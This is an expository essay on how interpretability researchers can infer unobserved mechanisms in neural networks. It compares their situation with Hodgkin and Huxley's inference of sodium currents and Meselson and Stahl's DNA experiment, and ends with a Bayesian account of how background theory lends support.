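# Background theory and inference to unobserved mechanisms in interpretability research

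## What is unobserved in a neural network whose every number can be read

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs by examining the computations inside it. Its findings are usually claims about what happens between input and output, for example that a language model works out one fact on the way to another, or that a group of components copies a name from earlier in a text. Biologists, chemists and geologists also routinely infer an unobserved step between a known cause and a known effect. They can often do so with some confidence because a theory that already has strong support makes that step probable. Interpretability researchers have no established theory of trained networks that they all accept, which raises the questions of how this kind of inference works and what else could make an inferred step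 probable.

### Inferring a step that nobody saw

A mechanism is a set of parts and their activities, organised so that together they produce a phenomenon. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same definition, which comes from philosophers of science. In the drive of a bicycle, for example, the pedals turn a toothed ring, the ring pulls the chain, and the chain turns the back wheel. The organisation matters as much as the parts, since the same parts in a heap would not turn the wheel.

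When a visitor presses a doorbell, a chime sounds in the hall, but nobody sees the current in the wire. The current is an unobserved intermediate, a step between a known cause and a known effect that people infer rather than directly detect. Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, notes that scientists often infer parts of a mechanism this way and treat them as fully part of it.

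Abduction means inferring a hypothesis because of what it would explain. The philosophical paper *Scientific Constitutive Abduction* gives the example of someone who sees marks in the snow and concludes that a deer walked by, because that would explain them. Part of the support for this conclusion comes from a separate belief that no elk live in the area. Without that belief, a deer would still explain the marks, but the conclusion would be much weaker.

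Philosophers disagree about whether abduction provides evidence for a hypothesis. Charles Sanders Peirce, who introduced the term, held that it only picks out hypotheses worth testing. *Scientific Constitutive Abduction* argues that scientists also treat it as evidence. Its main example is Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's 1952 work on nerve signals. The paper leaves open whether scientists are right to treat abduction this way.

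A background theory is a theory that people use to judge a hypothesis about a particular case, and its own evidence was gathered earlier and independently of that case. The belief about elk loosely resembles one. General knowledge of hoofed animals, such as which species leaves which print and where each one lives, comes closer. Zoologists developed that knowledge by studying other animals in other winters, so nobody shaped it to fit these marks. The part of the deer hypothesis's probability that comes from such knowledge is borrowed support.

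If a deer made the prints, they should be a certain size, but only if the snow has not thawed since, because melting widens a print. "The snow has not thawed" is an auxiliary assumption, a further claim the tracker needs to derive a testable prediction from the hypothesis. If the prints are too wide, either the hypothesis that a deer made them or the assumption about the snow may be false.

### What there is to read inside a language model

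A neural network is a long sequence of arithmetic operations on two kinds of numbers. The weights stay fixed after training, while the network computes the activations afresh for each input. Programmers choose the layout of the arithmetic, but an automated training procedure sets the weights, of which there may be billions. The people who build a network therefore still have to discover how it is organised, which is why Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, recommend that researchers study it much as biologists study an organism.

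Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers, a vector, for each one. This running vector is the residual stream. It passes through a series of layers, and each layer contains two kinds of component. Attention heads move information from one token's position to another's. Multi-layer perceptrons, or MLPs, transform the vector at each position separately. Every component takes the current vector as its input and adds its own output to it. After two layers, leaving aside a rescaling step called normalisation, the vector is

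h₂ = h₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂

where h₀ encodes the token itself, a₁ and a₂ are the summed outputs of the attention heads in each layer, and m₁ and m₂ are the outputs of the MLPs. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the same sum for any number of layers and call it central to the field, because it lets researchers credit each component with its own contribution. The terms are not independent of each other, though. The heads in layer two compute a₂ from a vector that already contains m₁, so a later component can build on an earlier one's result. If a model works something out in steps before it produces its next word, the steps happen here.

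Williams and colleagues complain that researchers use the word "feature" in two senses without distinguishing them. It can mean a property of the input or the task, such as "mentions the Golden Gate Bridge", or the pattern of activations that represents this property. The pattern is rarely a single neuron (one unit of an MLP), because many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers more often look for patterns spread over many units, particularly directions in the space of possible activations.

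A circuit is a set of connected components that researchers say carries out a particular computation. Barez and colleagues describe a well-known example in a small two-layer transformer. Given the sequence A B C A B, the model should predict C. A head in the first layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C also contains the information that the previous token was B. A head in the second layer, working at the final B, uses this information to locate the position of C and raises the probability of C.

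Researchers test such accounts with interventions, changing an activation or a weight and measuring the effect downstream. In ablation, they remove a component's contribution, for instance by setting it to zero. In activation patching, they run the model on two prompts and copy an activation from one run into the other. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) applies patching to GPT-2 small, an early language model, on a task where it must choose the right one of two names. The procedure copies activations from the run on an intact prompt into the run on a corrupted one, at one layer and token position at a time across 12 layers and 15 positions, and records how much each copy restores the correct answer. Steering, a simpler intervention, changes an activation without changing the weights. In the notation of *CircuitSteer* (2026), it replaces the vector h with h + λv, where v is a chosen direction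 and λ sets the strength.

### Complete recordings and unknown roles

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, ask the reader to imagine neuroscientists who can record every detail of a working brain and alter any part of it at will. They observe that researchers very nearly have this access to artificial networks, limited only by the amount of computation required. Hodgkin and Huxley had to infer the movements of ions that none of their instruments could follow. An interpretability researcher can print out every activation, so it is fair to ask what remains to be inferred.

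Geiger and colleagues construct a network small enough to check by hand. It has four inputs, which can be taken as digits of 0 or 1. Its task is to report whether two pairs of digits are alike, meaning that the digits are equal in both pairs or in neither. Two units in the first layer handle the first pair. One subtracts the second digit from the first, the other subtracts the first from the second, and both replace a negative result with zero. So the digits 1 and 0 give activations of 1 and 0, the digits 0 and 1 give 0 and 1, and two equal digits give 0 and 0.

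None of the network's numbers is labelled "the digits match". That variable corresponds to the two first-layer units having equal values, but an observer could just as truthfully describe the first unit as registering "the first digit is larger". To find out which description fits the computation, the observer has to look at the next layer, which gives the two units identical weights. The network therefore passes on only the sum of their activations. This sum depends on whether the digits differ but not on which is larger, although anyone can read which is larger perfectly from the first layer.

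When there are only thirteen variables, a person can work through the arithmetic by hand in an afternoon. The arithmetic in a model with billions of weights is just as open to inspection, but nobody can follow it this way. Researchers do not observe the computational role of the numbers, meaning which variable they stand for and which step they carry out. A better recording device would not help, because every number is already recorded. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the same distinction, treating neurons and attention heads as parts of the architecture and features as "hypotheses about variables used by the model".

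Researchers can read every activation in a network with almost no assumptions, but they need several auxiliary assumptions to treat an activation patching score as evidence about a mechanism. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that patching results can change depending on how the researcher corrupts the prompt and measures success.

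The standard example in a real language model comes from Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that the company Anthropic released in 2024, the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model continued with "Austin". Perhaps it first computed "Texas" and then found the capital of Texas. Or perhaps it had met similar sentences in training and went straight from "Dallas" and "capital" to "Austin". On the two-step hypothesis "Texas" is an unobserved intermediate, since it appears neither in the prompt nor in the answer. (Lindsey and colleagues conclude from interventions that both routes operate side by side.)

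### Present, used, and in a stated role

"The model computes Texas" can mean at least three things, and the evidence for one of them may be no evidence for the next.

The weakest reading is that information about the state is present in the activations. Researchers usually test for this with a probe, a small separate classifier trained to predict a property from the activations. This is a low bar. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) observe in *Use and usability* that if carrying information is enough to represent something, then a person's heart rate represents their excitement. They also mention the retina, whose output contains the identity of the objects in view but needs much more processing to make it explicit. The problem is acute for the Dallas prompt because Dallas is in Texas, so the encoding of the word "Dallas" already fixes the state before the first layer runs. A sufficiently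 flexible probe could supply the geography itself.

A stronger reading is that the model uses the information, meaning that later computation depends on it. Animals can carry information without using it. In maze experiments that Edward Tolman reported in 1948, which *Scientific Constitutive Abduction* discusses, rats wandered for days without a reward and seemed to learn little. After they found food, their errors fell sharply almost immediately, and Tolman concluded that they had been learning the layout before the reward appeared. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image models that count objects and finds mismatches in both directions between what probes can recover and what the model uses. In the final layer, probes recover the count accurately from the vectors at the objects' positions, yet patching those vectors no longer affects the prediction. In the middle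 layers, patching the corresponding vectors flips the prediction, even though probes recover little about the count from them.

Some researchers stop at this point, which is reasonable for many purposes. *Representation biases* (2025) describes a pragmatic standard from neuroscience: a pattern of activity counts as a representation if its content can be reliably decoded and if intervening on it changes behaviour in the expected way. Meeting this standard helps establish what a pattern stands for, but not what operation the system performs with it.

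The strongest reading is that the pattern stands for the state, with earlier components deriving it from "Dallas" and later components using it to find a capital. Suppose an intervention on the pattern stops the model from answering "Austin". One would expect this result if the pattern played that role, but equally if it merely raised the probability of the word "Austin", with no separate step for the state. Hu and colleagues give a cautionary case from neuroscience. When a certain region of a zebra finch's brain is suddenly silenced, the bird's song breaks down immediately, but after permanent damage to the region the song recovers. The sudden silencing had disturbed circuits further downstream, so its effect was a poor guide to what the region itself did. Hu and colleagues advise stating the operation that a component supposedly performs and deriving predictions from it, including which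 downstream quantities should change and which should not.

That advice depends on having a hypothesis specific enough to yield such predictions, and researchers do not yet agree on what one should contain. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), the field still lacks a shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description". The person looking at marks in the snow could rely on what others had learned about deer and elk. It is much less clear what background knowledge could make a claim about a computational role credible, such as the claim that a pattern of activations represents "Texas" and that the model uses it to find a capital.

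## How Hodgkin and Huxley inferred ion movements they could not track

In 1952 the physiologists Hodgkin and Huxley made two claims about unobserved steps in a nerve signal. They argued that sodium ions carry the first part of the electric current across the nerve's membrane, and supported this with a theory that chemists had first worked out on salt solutions. They also suggested how the membrane might let those ions through. Their equations for this step fitted their measurements closely, but they had no established theory of how a membrane is built. They presented the first claim as well supported and warned readers not to take the success of the equations as evidence for the second.

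### A theory from outside nerve physiology

An axon is the long fibre that carries a nerve cell's signals. A thin membrane separates the fluid inside it from the fluid outside. Both fluids contain ions, which are atoms with an electric charge. The inside is rich in potassium ions and poor in sodium ions, and the outside is the reverse. When the axon is at rest, its inside is about 60 millivolts (mV) negative relative to the outside. A signal, or action potential, is a brief reversal of this voltage that travels along the fibre.

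*A companion guide to the Hodgkin-Huxley papers* (Brown, 2022) traces the theory to the chemist Walther Nernst, who used a tube to join two vessels of salt solution at different concentrations. As salt passed from the stronger solution to the weaker, a current flowed between electrodes in the vessels. Nernst found that the voltage depended on the temperature and on the logarithm of the ratio of the two concentrations.

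In 1902 Julius Bernstein applied this result to living cells. He proposed that the membrane of a resting nerve lets potassium through but not other ions. Aizawa and Headley (2022) describe in *Abduction and Composition* how he measured about 50 mV between the cut end of a frog nerve and an intact stretch, and found that this voltage changed linearly with the nerve's temperature. Both results agreed with Nernst's equation for potassium.

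Bernstein also supposed that the membrane loses its selectivity during a signal, which would bring the voltage to about zero. Physiologists who put electrodes inside the squid's giant axon found that the voltage went well past zero. Hodgkin and Katz (1949), in *The effect of sodium ions on the electrical activity*, put the resting voltage at about −50 mV and the size of the action potential at about 100 mV, so the inside of the axon must become positive. Huxley (2002) recalled that he and Hodgkin had published four possible explanations for this overshoot in 1945 and that all four were wrong.

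The explanation that lasted was that the membrane briefly becomes permeable to sodium in particular. Measurements had put the sodium concentration inside the axon at less than a tenth of that in sea water. Aizawa and Headley calculate from Nernst's equation that a difference of this size gives a voltage of about +56 mV, close to the peak of the action potential. When Hodgkin and Katz replaced some of the sodium outside the axon with a sugar, the peak fell as the equation predicted over a range of concentrations. So the sodium hypothesis had good evidence before 1952, but physiologists still lacked a way to separate the sodium current from everything else that happens during a signal.

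### Holding the voltage still

During a normal signal, the current, voltage and permeability of the membrane all change at once, and each affects the others. To test the sodium hypothesis, physiologists needed to hold the voltage fixed while they recorded the current. According to *The Long Journey from Animal Electricity to the Discovery of Ion Channels*, George Marmont began to develop a device for this, the voltage clamp, in Kenneth Cole's laboratory just after the war. *Measurement of current-voltage relations in the membrane of the giant axon* (Hodgkin, Huxley and Katz, 1952) describes their version.

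Hodgkin and Huxley pushed two fine silver wires down the middle of a squid axon, which is exceptionally wide at 0.4 to 0.8 millimetres across. One wire measured the voltage across the membrane. An amplifier compared this voltage with the one the experimenters had chosen and passed current through the other wire to cancel any difference. For example, if positive ions flowed into the axon, the amplifier drew off an equal amount of charge. The experimenters could therefore measure how much current was crossing the membrane at each moment.

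The total current I has two parts:

I = C dV/dt + Iᵢ

The first part is charge that builds up on the two faces of the membrane without crossing it. It depends on the membrane's capacity C and how fast the voltage V is changing. The second part, Iᵢ, is the current of ions that cross the membrane. Once the clamp holds V constant, dV/dt is zero and only the ionic current remains. But Iᵢ is the total across all types of ion. Sodium ions moving inward would give the same reading as potassium ions moving inward at the same rate, or negative chloride ions moving outward at that rate.

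### Taking the sodium away

In *Currents carried by sodium and potassium ions through the membrane*, Hodgkin and Huxley (1952) depolarised an axon, making its inside 65 mV less negative, and held the voltage there. With the axon in ordinary sea water, current flowed briefly inward, then turned outward and stayed outward. The inward phase was surprising because an ordinary electrical resistance would have passed current outward from the start.

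They then replaced the sea water with a solution that had choline, another positive ion, in place of all the sodium. The inward current disappeared, and a small early hump of outward current replaced it. The late outward current fell by only 15 to 20 per cent. When they put the sea water back, the inward current returned. It was slightly weaker than before, but axons kept in sea water for the same length of time showed a similar decline, so Hodgkin and Huxley did not attribute the decline to the choline.

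This experiment established that the early inward current depends on sodium outside the axon. It did not yet establish that sodium ions carry the current, since sodium might, for example, help some other ion to enter. (Similarly, showing that a network uses a pattern of activations does not show what role the pattern plays.) The outward hump is harder to explain if sodium only helps another ion to enter. If sodium ions do carry the current, the few already inside the axon should flow out when there are none outside to flow in, which would produce such a hump.

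In the second experiment they used the same three solutions but varied the depolarisation from 14 to 112 mV. The concentration difference drives sodium ions inward. The voltage also pulls them inward while the inside is negative, but pushes them outward when it is positive. Increasing the depolarisation far enough should therefore stop the sodium current and then reverse it. In sea water, the early current ran outward at 112 mV. In the choline solution, it ran outward at every depolarisation except the weakest, where any early current was too small to detect.

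### How far the reversal point should move

The voltage at which the inward and outward flows of an ion are equal is its equilibrium potential. Nernst's equation gives it, in the modern form, as

E = (RT/zF) ln(outside concentration / inside concentration)

where R is the gas constant, T the absolute temperature, z the charge of the ion (+1 for sodium) and F Faraday's constant, the amount of charge in one mole of singly charged ions. In the 1952 papers the inside concentration is on top, because the voltages there have the opposite sign from the modern ones.

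The equation gives the voltage E at which the electrical work of moving ions across the membrane offsets the work that the concentration difference can supply. This balance is the same whether the ions go through a hole or cross attached to another molecule, so Hodgkin and Huxley could use the equation without knowing how ions get across.

Suppose that the sodium concentration outside falls to a tenth of its normal value. Subtracting the old equilibrium potential from the new one makes the inside concentration cancel out:

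E(new) − E(old) = (RT/F) ln(1/10)

At 6.3 °C, the temperature of one of the axons, RT/F is about 24 mV. Since ln(1/10) is about −2.3, reducing the outside concentration to a tenth should lower the equilibrium potential by about 55 mV. Reducing it to 30 per cent should lower the potential by about 29 mV. Neither calculation requires an estimate of any property of the squid's membrane.

Hodgkin and Huxley made the comparison four times, using two axons. In one case, the early current reversed at a depolarisation of 96 mV in sea water but at 45 mV in the solution with a tenth of the sodium, a difference of 51 mV. They measured these depolarisations from the resting voltage, which was about 4 mV more negative in the low-sodium solution, so the observed shift was 55 mV.

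| Axon | Outside sodium, relative to sea water | Predicted fall in equilibrium potential | Observed fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30% | 28.9 mV | 30 mV |
| 20 | 10% | 55.3 mV | 55 mV |
| 21 | 10% | 55.6 mV | 56 mV |
| 21 | 10% | 55.6 mV | 54 mV |

The comparison used only two axons, and the correction for the resting voltage was an average from separate experiments, so the agreement to within a millivolt or two is partly luck. But the 55 mV shift is large compared with these errors, and the prediction had no constant that could be adjusted to make it fit. If another ion carried the early current, there would be no obvious reason for the reversal point to move by this amount when the experimenters diluted the sodium.

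Nernst's equation helped the sodium hypothesis in two ways. Combined with the known concentrations, it implied that sodium would rush in and make the inside of the axon positive if the membrane let it through. This support came from background theory and made the hypothesis plausible before anyone had clamped an axon. The equation also let Hodgkin and Huxley predict, in millivolts, the effect of changing the bathing solution. The shifts they measured were new evidence about the squid axon, but without the equation they would not have known to look for a shift of 55 mV.

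### The other beliefs behind the test

Unlike the shift, the equilibrium potential itself depends on the sodium concentration inside the axon, so Hodgkin and Huxley could also check their account against measurements of that concentration. In fresh axons they found the reversal point at about +45 to +50 mV. Sea water contains about 460 millimoles of sodium per kilogram of water, so by Nernst's equation the axon should contain 60 to 70. Other researchers had found about 50 in freshly dissected axons and about 100 in axons that had stood for two or three hours. A value between the two is reasonable for axons in the middle of an experiment.

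Several auxiliary assumptions were specific to the experiment. One was that choline is inert, supported by evidence that replacing sodium with choline stops an axon from firing but does not reduce its resting voltage. Another was that ratios of concentration could be used in place of ratios of activity, the effective concentration that an exact calculation would use. Hodgkin and Huxley defended this by noting that the two solutions had the same total ionic strength.

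Hodgkin and Huxley needed stronger assumptions to work out how much of the current was sodium at each moment. They assumed that removing sodium leaves the potassium current unchanged, and that it alters the size or direction of the sodium current but not its timing. They chose these as the simplest assumptions available and wrote that only the consistency of the results could justify them. The results were not entirely consistent. In one set of curves, the calculated sodium current changed direction two milliseconds into the pulse, and they attributed this to known errors in the method.

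Hodgkin and Huxley also concluded that potassium carries the late outward current, but their own experiments gave them less evidence for this. An outward current hardly depends on how much potassium is outside the axon, so they could not easily repeat the dilution test. They relied instead on earlier evidence that potassium leaves the axon as a signal subsides, and on unpublished experiments that had traced potassium in cuttlefish axons. Aizawa and Headley describe this part of the argument as a piecemeal collection of results.

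### Particles fitted to a curve

The sodium experiments left open what changes in the membrane to let the ions through. Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), in *A quantitative description of membrane current and its application*, approached this through conductance, which is the current of an ion divided by the force driving it. When they depolarised an axon, its potassium conductance rose slowly at first and then faster. When they restored the resting voltage, the conductance began to fall without any such delay. They described this behaviour with two equations:

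g = ḡ n⁴

dn/dt = α(1 − n) − βn

Here g is the potassium conductance and ḡ is its maximum. The variable n lies between 0 and 1, and the rates α and β depend on the voltage. The fourth power makes the conductance rise slowly at first, because n⁴ is only about 0.06 when n reaches 0.5. Sodium conductance rises and then falls while the voltage stays fixed, so its formula is ḡm³h, where ḡ is now the maximum sodium conductance. The variable m behaves much like n, and h decreases as the sodium conductance falls.

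One physical interpretation of the equations is that a potassium ion may be able to cross the membrane only where four similar charged particles all occupy the right position. If n is the proportion of particles in that position and they move independently, the chance of finding all four there is n⁴. Physiologists now call these gating particles. But in 1952 nobody knew the thickness or composition of the membrane, and no theory implied that there should be four particles. A fifth or sixth power might have fitted the curves better, but Hodgkin and Huxley decided the improvement was not worth the extra complication.

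The equations nevertheless reproduced the shape and speed of the action potential and the period afterwards when an axon is hard to excite. Hodgkin and Huxley had taken the constants from the voltage clamp records and had not adjusted them to fit these results. But they insisted that "the success of the equations is no evidence in favour of the mechanism". They thought equations of a very different form could have described the clamp data equally well and would probably have made equally good predictions. They did consider it established that fairly simple changes in permeability are enough to explain the signal.

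Hodgkin and Huxley had already seen a wrong mechanism fit part of the data. They began their experiments with the hypothesis that each sodium ion crosses the membrane attached to a negatively charged carrier molecule. They calculated how the current should then vary with voltage, and the result agreed reasonably well with measurements taken 0.2 milliseconds after a depolarisation. But the movement of the carriers should also have produced a large outward current before the inward one, and they found no sign of it in their records. *Biophysics of a Trespasser* discusses their disappointment that the results had disproved their working hypothesis.

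Hodgkin and Huxley could draw on established theory for one part of their account of gating. A change of only 4 mV in membrane potential multiplied the sodium conductance by e, or about 2.7. Boltzmann's principle, from statistical physics, relates the proportion of particles in each of two positions to the energy difference between them. By this principle, a particle with a single charge would need a change of about 25 mV to produce the same effect, so something in the membrane must respond as though it carried about six charges. Hodgkin and Huxley found it hard to escape the conclusion that a charged component of the membrane moves. They could not tell from the theory how this component was built, because one molecule with six charges would explain the sensitivity to voltage as well as six molecules with one charge each.

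### What later instruments found

*Acoustic neuromodulation from a basic science prospective* credits Hodgkin and Huxley with postulating ion channels, the proteins through which ions pass, in their 1952 model. *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist* says, more accurately, that the 1952 papers never refer to channels and describe the membrane purely mathematically. Hodgkin and Huxley left open the possibility that some other kind of carrier takes sodium across the membrane.

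In 1976 Erwin Neher and Bert Sakmann introduced the patch clamp, which can record the current through a single channel. *Statistical field theory of the transmission of nerve impulses* gives an example of 6.6 trillionths of an ampere, or about 41 million ions per second through one pore. Carriers move ions far more slowly. The recordings also showed that each channel opens and closes at random. The smooth rise in conductance that Hodgkin and Huxley had measured was the combined effect of a great many channels, each switching abruptly.

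In 1998, Roderick MacKinnon and colleagues crystallised a potassium channel and worked out its structure. Potassium channels have four subunits, and in voltage-sensitive ones each subunit has a charged segment that moves when the voltage changes. These four segments match the exponent in Hodgkin and Huxley's n⁴, but the match is partly luck, because they chose four partly to keep the equation simple. Their sodium formula matches the channel less well. The m³ term would suggest three voltage-sensing parts, but the sodium channel has four. The formula also treats activation (m) and inactivation (h) as independent, although inactivation depends on activation. Clay (2005) concludes in *Axonal excitability revisited* that the model needs revision even for the squid giant axon.

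A simplifying assumption about the ions also failed. In the sodium paper, Hodgkin and Huxley assumed that each ion's chance of crossing is unaffected by the other ions present, and used this to predict the size of the sodium current in dilute solutions. Hopper and Brown recount in *The Independence Principle* that Hodgkin and Richard Keynes later obtained potassium data that did not fit this assumption. Hodgkin and Keynes proposed a long pore instead, and crystallography supported them decades later. The failure did not affect the reversal test, because Nernst's equation does not require ions to cross independently.

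### Abduction or paired interventions

Philosophers disagree about what kind of reasoning justified the sodium hypothesis. Aizawa and Headley regard the reasoning as abduction from the measured currents. The explanation is compositional, meaning that the moving ions make up the early current rather than causing it as a separate, later event.

*Scientific Constitutive Abduction* develops this reading and finds four features in the case. Hodgkin and Huxley intended the inference to confirm the hypothesis to some degree, and they relied on background beliefs about concentrations and Nernst's equation. They also inferred something they had not directly detected. Finally, the movement of ions they inferred was different in kind from their evidence, which was a measured current. When someone finds that three samples of copper melt at 1085 °C and concludes that all copper does, the conclusion is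 of the same kind as the evidence.

The paper gives three reasons for thinking that Hodgkin and Huxley meant to confirm the hypothesis and not just propose it. They gave three arguments for it, although one would have been enough to propose it. They never switched to a different kind of argument to confirm it. And they wrote that their results "support" it. The first reason is persuasive, but the last is weak because scientists use that word loosely. Abduction may be an incomplete description of the third argument, in which they derived a specific number from the hypothesis and compared it with a measurement. Philosophers would also call this testing a prediction.

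In the main rival account, the philosopher Carl Craver and others hold that scientists confirm such claims with pairs of experiments. In one, they intervene on the whole and detect a change in a part, as when they show a person a picture and measure blood oxygen in a region of the brain. In the other, they intervene on a part and detect a change in the whole, as when they damage a region of an animal's brain and see whether it performs a task less well. Craver calls such experiments indispensable. Aizawa and Headley object that Hodgkin and Huxley could not have carried out the first kind. They could manipulate the axon's voltage, but they could not directly detect the ions' movements at the same time.

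A defender of paired experiments could reply that Hodgkin and colleagues had much of such a pair in a looser form. Replacing the sodium in the bath comes close to intervening on a part, although Aizawa and Headley count it as a manipulation of the whole preparation. Hodgkin and colleagues also cited earlier findings that sodium enters and potassium leaves a nerve when it conducts impulses. Aizawa and Headley would not accept this as a pair, because they understand Craver's view to require that both measurements come from the same preparation. The sodium case is a clear counterexample to the claim that paired experiments are indispensable if that requirement is correct, but a much less clear one if scientists may combine results from different axons.

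Aizawa and Headley also suggest that paired experiments might themselves confirm a hypothesis by abduction, because the hypothesis would explain the experiments' results. This fits the sodium case well. The intervention of replacing the sodium showed that the early current depended on sodium, but a strong case that sodium ions carried the current also required Nernst's equation and a measured shift of about 55 mV.

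## How a well-supported theory makes a mechanism more probable

Nernst's equation made the sodium hypothesis plausible before Hodgkin and Huxley tested it, and gave them a numerical prediction to test. Scientists mainly use background theories to rule out some candidates for an unobserved mechanism, to work out what a candidate should produce, and to justify trusting their instruments. Matthew Meselson and Frank Stahl used established science in all three ways in 1957, when they investigated how cells copy DNA.

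### Three proposals for copying DNA

A DNA molecule has two strands that wind around each other. Each strand is a sequence of chemical units called bases, and each kind of base pairs with only one kind on the opposite strand. James Watson and Francis Crick, who proposed this structure in 1953, remarked that it suggested a way for cells to copy DNA. The strands could separate, and each could serve as the template for a new partner. Each resulting molecule would contain one old strand and one new one, so biologists call this semi-conservative replication.

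In *The Crux of Crucial Experiments*, Weber describes the two main rivals. In Gunther Stent's conservative mechanism, the old molecule stays intact and the copy is made entirely of new material. In Max Delbrück's dispersive mechanism, both molecules end up with pieces of old material scattered among the new.

Biologists had few candidates because they knew a good deal about what any mechanism had to achieve. The copy must have the same sequence of bases as the original, and base pairing was an obvious way to ensure this. All three mechanisms therefore use existing DNA as a template. But background knowledge also gave biologists reason to doubt the mechanism that turned out to be right. Delbrück objected that the twisted strands would have to uncoil before they could separate, and in a fast-growing bacterium the molecule would have to spin extremely fast. Biologists have since found enzymes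 that cut and rejoin the strands quickly enough for them to uncoil.

Meselson and Stahl grew bacteria on nitrogen-15, a heavy form of nitrogen that the bacteria built into their DNA. They then moved them to ordinary nitrogen-14 and took samples as the bacteria multiplied. Any DNA the bacteria made after the move would be lighter. The three mechanisms distribute the old, heavy material differently, so each implies a different set of DNA densities.

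| | After one generation | After two generations |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-conservative | all intermediate | half intermediate, half light |
| Conservative | half heavy, half light | a quarter heavy, the rest light |
| Dispersive | all intermediate | all between intermediate and light |
| Bands observed | intermediate | intermediate and light |

### Why the density readings were credible

The difference in density was far too small for an ordinary balance. Meselson and Stahl put the DNA into a strong solution of caesium chloride, a heavy salt, and spun it at very high speed for many hours. The spinning makes the solution denser towards the outer end of the tube. The DNA collects where the solution has the same density as it does, and forms a band visible under ultraviolet light.

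The intermediate band lay exactly halfway between the heavy band and the light one. Meselson and Stahl wanted to conclude that this DNA contained equal amounts of old and new nitrogen, but halfway in position means halfway in density only if the density of the solution rises steadily along the tube. They had good reason to think that it did. Theodor Svedberg had worked out much of the theory of such centrifuges in the 1920s, and Meselson extended it to very dense solutions in his doctoral thesis. At equilibrium, the centrifugal force and the buoyancy of the DNA balance at one distance r₀ from the axis, while random molecular motion spreads the molecules out around it. Meselson showed that their concentration should follow a bell curve with variance

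σ² = RT / (M v ω² r₀ · dρ/dr)

where R is the gas constant, T the temperature, M the molecular weight of the DNA, v the volume it takes up per gram, ω the speed of rotation and dρ/dr the steepness of the density gradient at r₀. The position of a band therefore depends on density, and its width depends on molecular weight. When Meselson and Stahl tried the method on DNA from a virus, the band matched the predicted curve very closely.

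No part of this theory depends on how cells copy DNA, so a supporter of the conservative mechanism had as much reason to accept the density readings as a supporter of Watson and Crick. The theory also explains why a large mistake about the length of the DNA molecules did no harm. Meselson and Stahl did not know that the needles they used to load the samples broke the DNA into much shorter pieces. But the method sorts molecules by density, and a broken piece of DNA is as dense as the whole.

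The theory of the centrifuge could not establish what the intermediate band consisted of. The band might have contained old, heavy molecules joined end to end with new, light ones. These pairs would have had the same average density, so the conservative mechanism could still have been correct. In print, Meselson and Stahl claimed only to have shown how the old atoms are distributed. Privately they thought that Watson and Crick were right, although Meselson allowed for "a diabolical camouflage" in a verse to Watson about the result. About five years later, Meselson's student Ron Rolfe broke the DNA into smaller fragments with sound waves and found that its density did not change. This counted strongly against end-to-end pairs, because breaking them should have produced some separate heavy and light fragments.

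Weber argues that the experiment was strong evidence even before Rolfe's result. The semi-conservative mechanism and the known workings of the apparatus were enough to produce the bands. The conservative mechanism needed a further process to join the molecules, which the hypothesis gave no reason to expect. This is a good argument, but it depends on how unlikely such joining was, which biologists could judge only from what they already knew about DNA.

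### Putting numbers on borrowed support

A simple formula shows how judgments of this kind combine. Let M be the hypothesis that a particular mechanism is at work, and let A be the claim that a background theory is true and applies to the system in question. Then

P(M) = P(M|A) P(A) + P(M|not A) P(not A)

where P(M|A) is the probability of M if A is true. The formula averages over the two possibilities, that the theory holds here and that it does not, and weights each by its probability.

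As an invented example, suppose that researchers give a theory a probability of 0.95. They also think that, if it is true, there is a 0.9 chance that it applies to their system. P(A) is then 0.95 × 0.9, or 0.855. If the mechanism has a probability of 0.8 when A is true and 0.1 when it is not,

P(M) = 0.8 × 0.855 + 0.1 × 0.145 ≈ 0.70

If P(A) is only 0.4, the same calculation gives 0.38. P(A) can be this low without the theory being any less credible. The theory could still have a probability of 0.95 while researchers put the chance that it applies to their system at about 42 per cent.

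Rearranging the formula isolates the borrowed support:

P(M) − P(M|not A) = P(A) × [P(M|A) − P(M|not A)]

In the first version of the example this is 0.855 × 0.7, or about 0.60, so most of the mechanism's probability of 0.70 comes from the theory. The right-hand side is a product, so even a theory that certainly applies gives no support if the mechanism would be just as probable without it.

Now suppose that an experiment produces a result that is ten times likelier if M is true than if it is false. The easiest way to include this is through odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. The result multiplies the odds by ten. A probability of 0.70 corresponds to odds of about 2.3, which become 23, and this is a probability of 0.96. Starting from 0.38, the same result gives 0.86. Without any help from the theory, M would have started at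 0.1 and reached only 0.53. (These figures assume that the theory makes no difference to how likely the result is, once it is settled whether M is true. When scientists also use the theory to derive the prediction, as Hodgkin and Huxley did, a doubt about the theory weakens the test as well.)

The factor of ten depends on a judgment about rival mechanisms, since "if M is false" covers all of them. Suppose the result has a probability of 0.8 under M and 0.08 under every rival the researchers have thought of. If those are the only rivals, the factor is ten. But suppose they have missed one that predicts the result as well as M does and accounts for a quarter of the probability that M is false. The probability of the result if M is false is then 0.75 × 0.08 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.26, and the factor falls to about three.

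| P(A) | P(M) before the experiment | After a result 10 times likelier under M | After a result about 3 times likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.855 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| 0.4 | 0.38 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.25 |

An overlooked rival hypothesis changes the probability least in the top row, where the theory already provides strong support. In the bottom row, accounting for it changes the hypothesis from slightly more likely than not to probably false.

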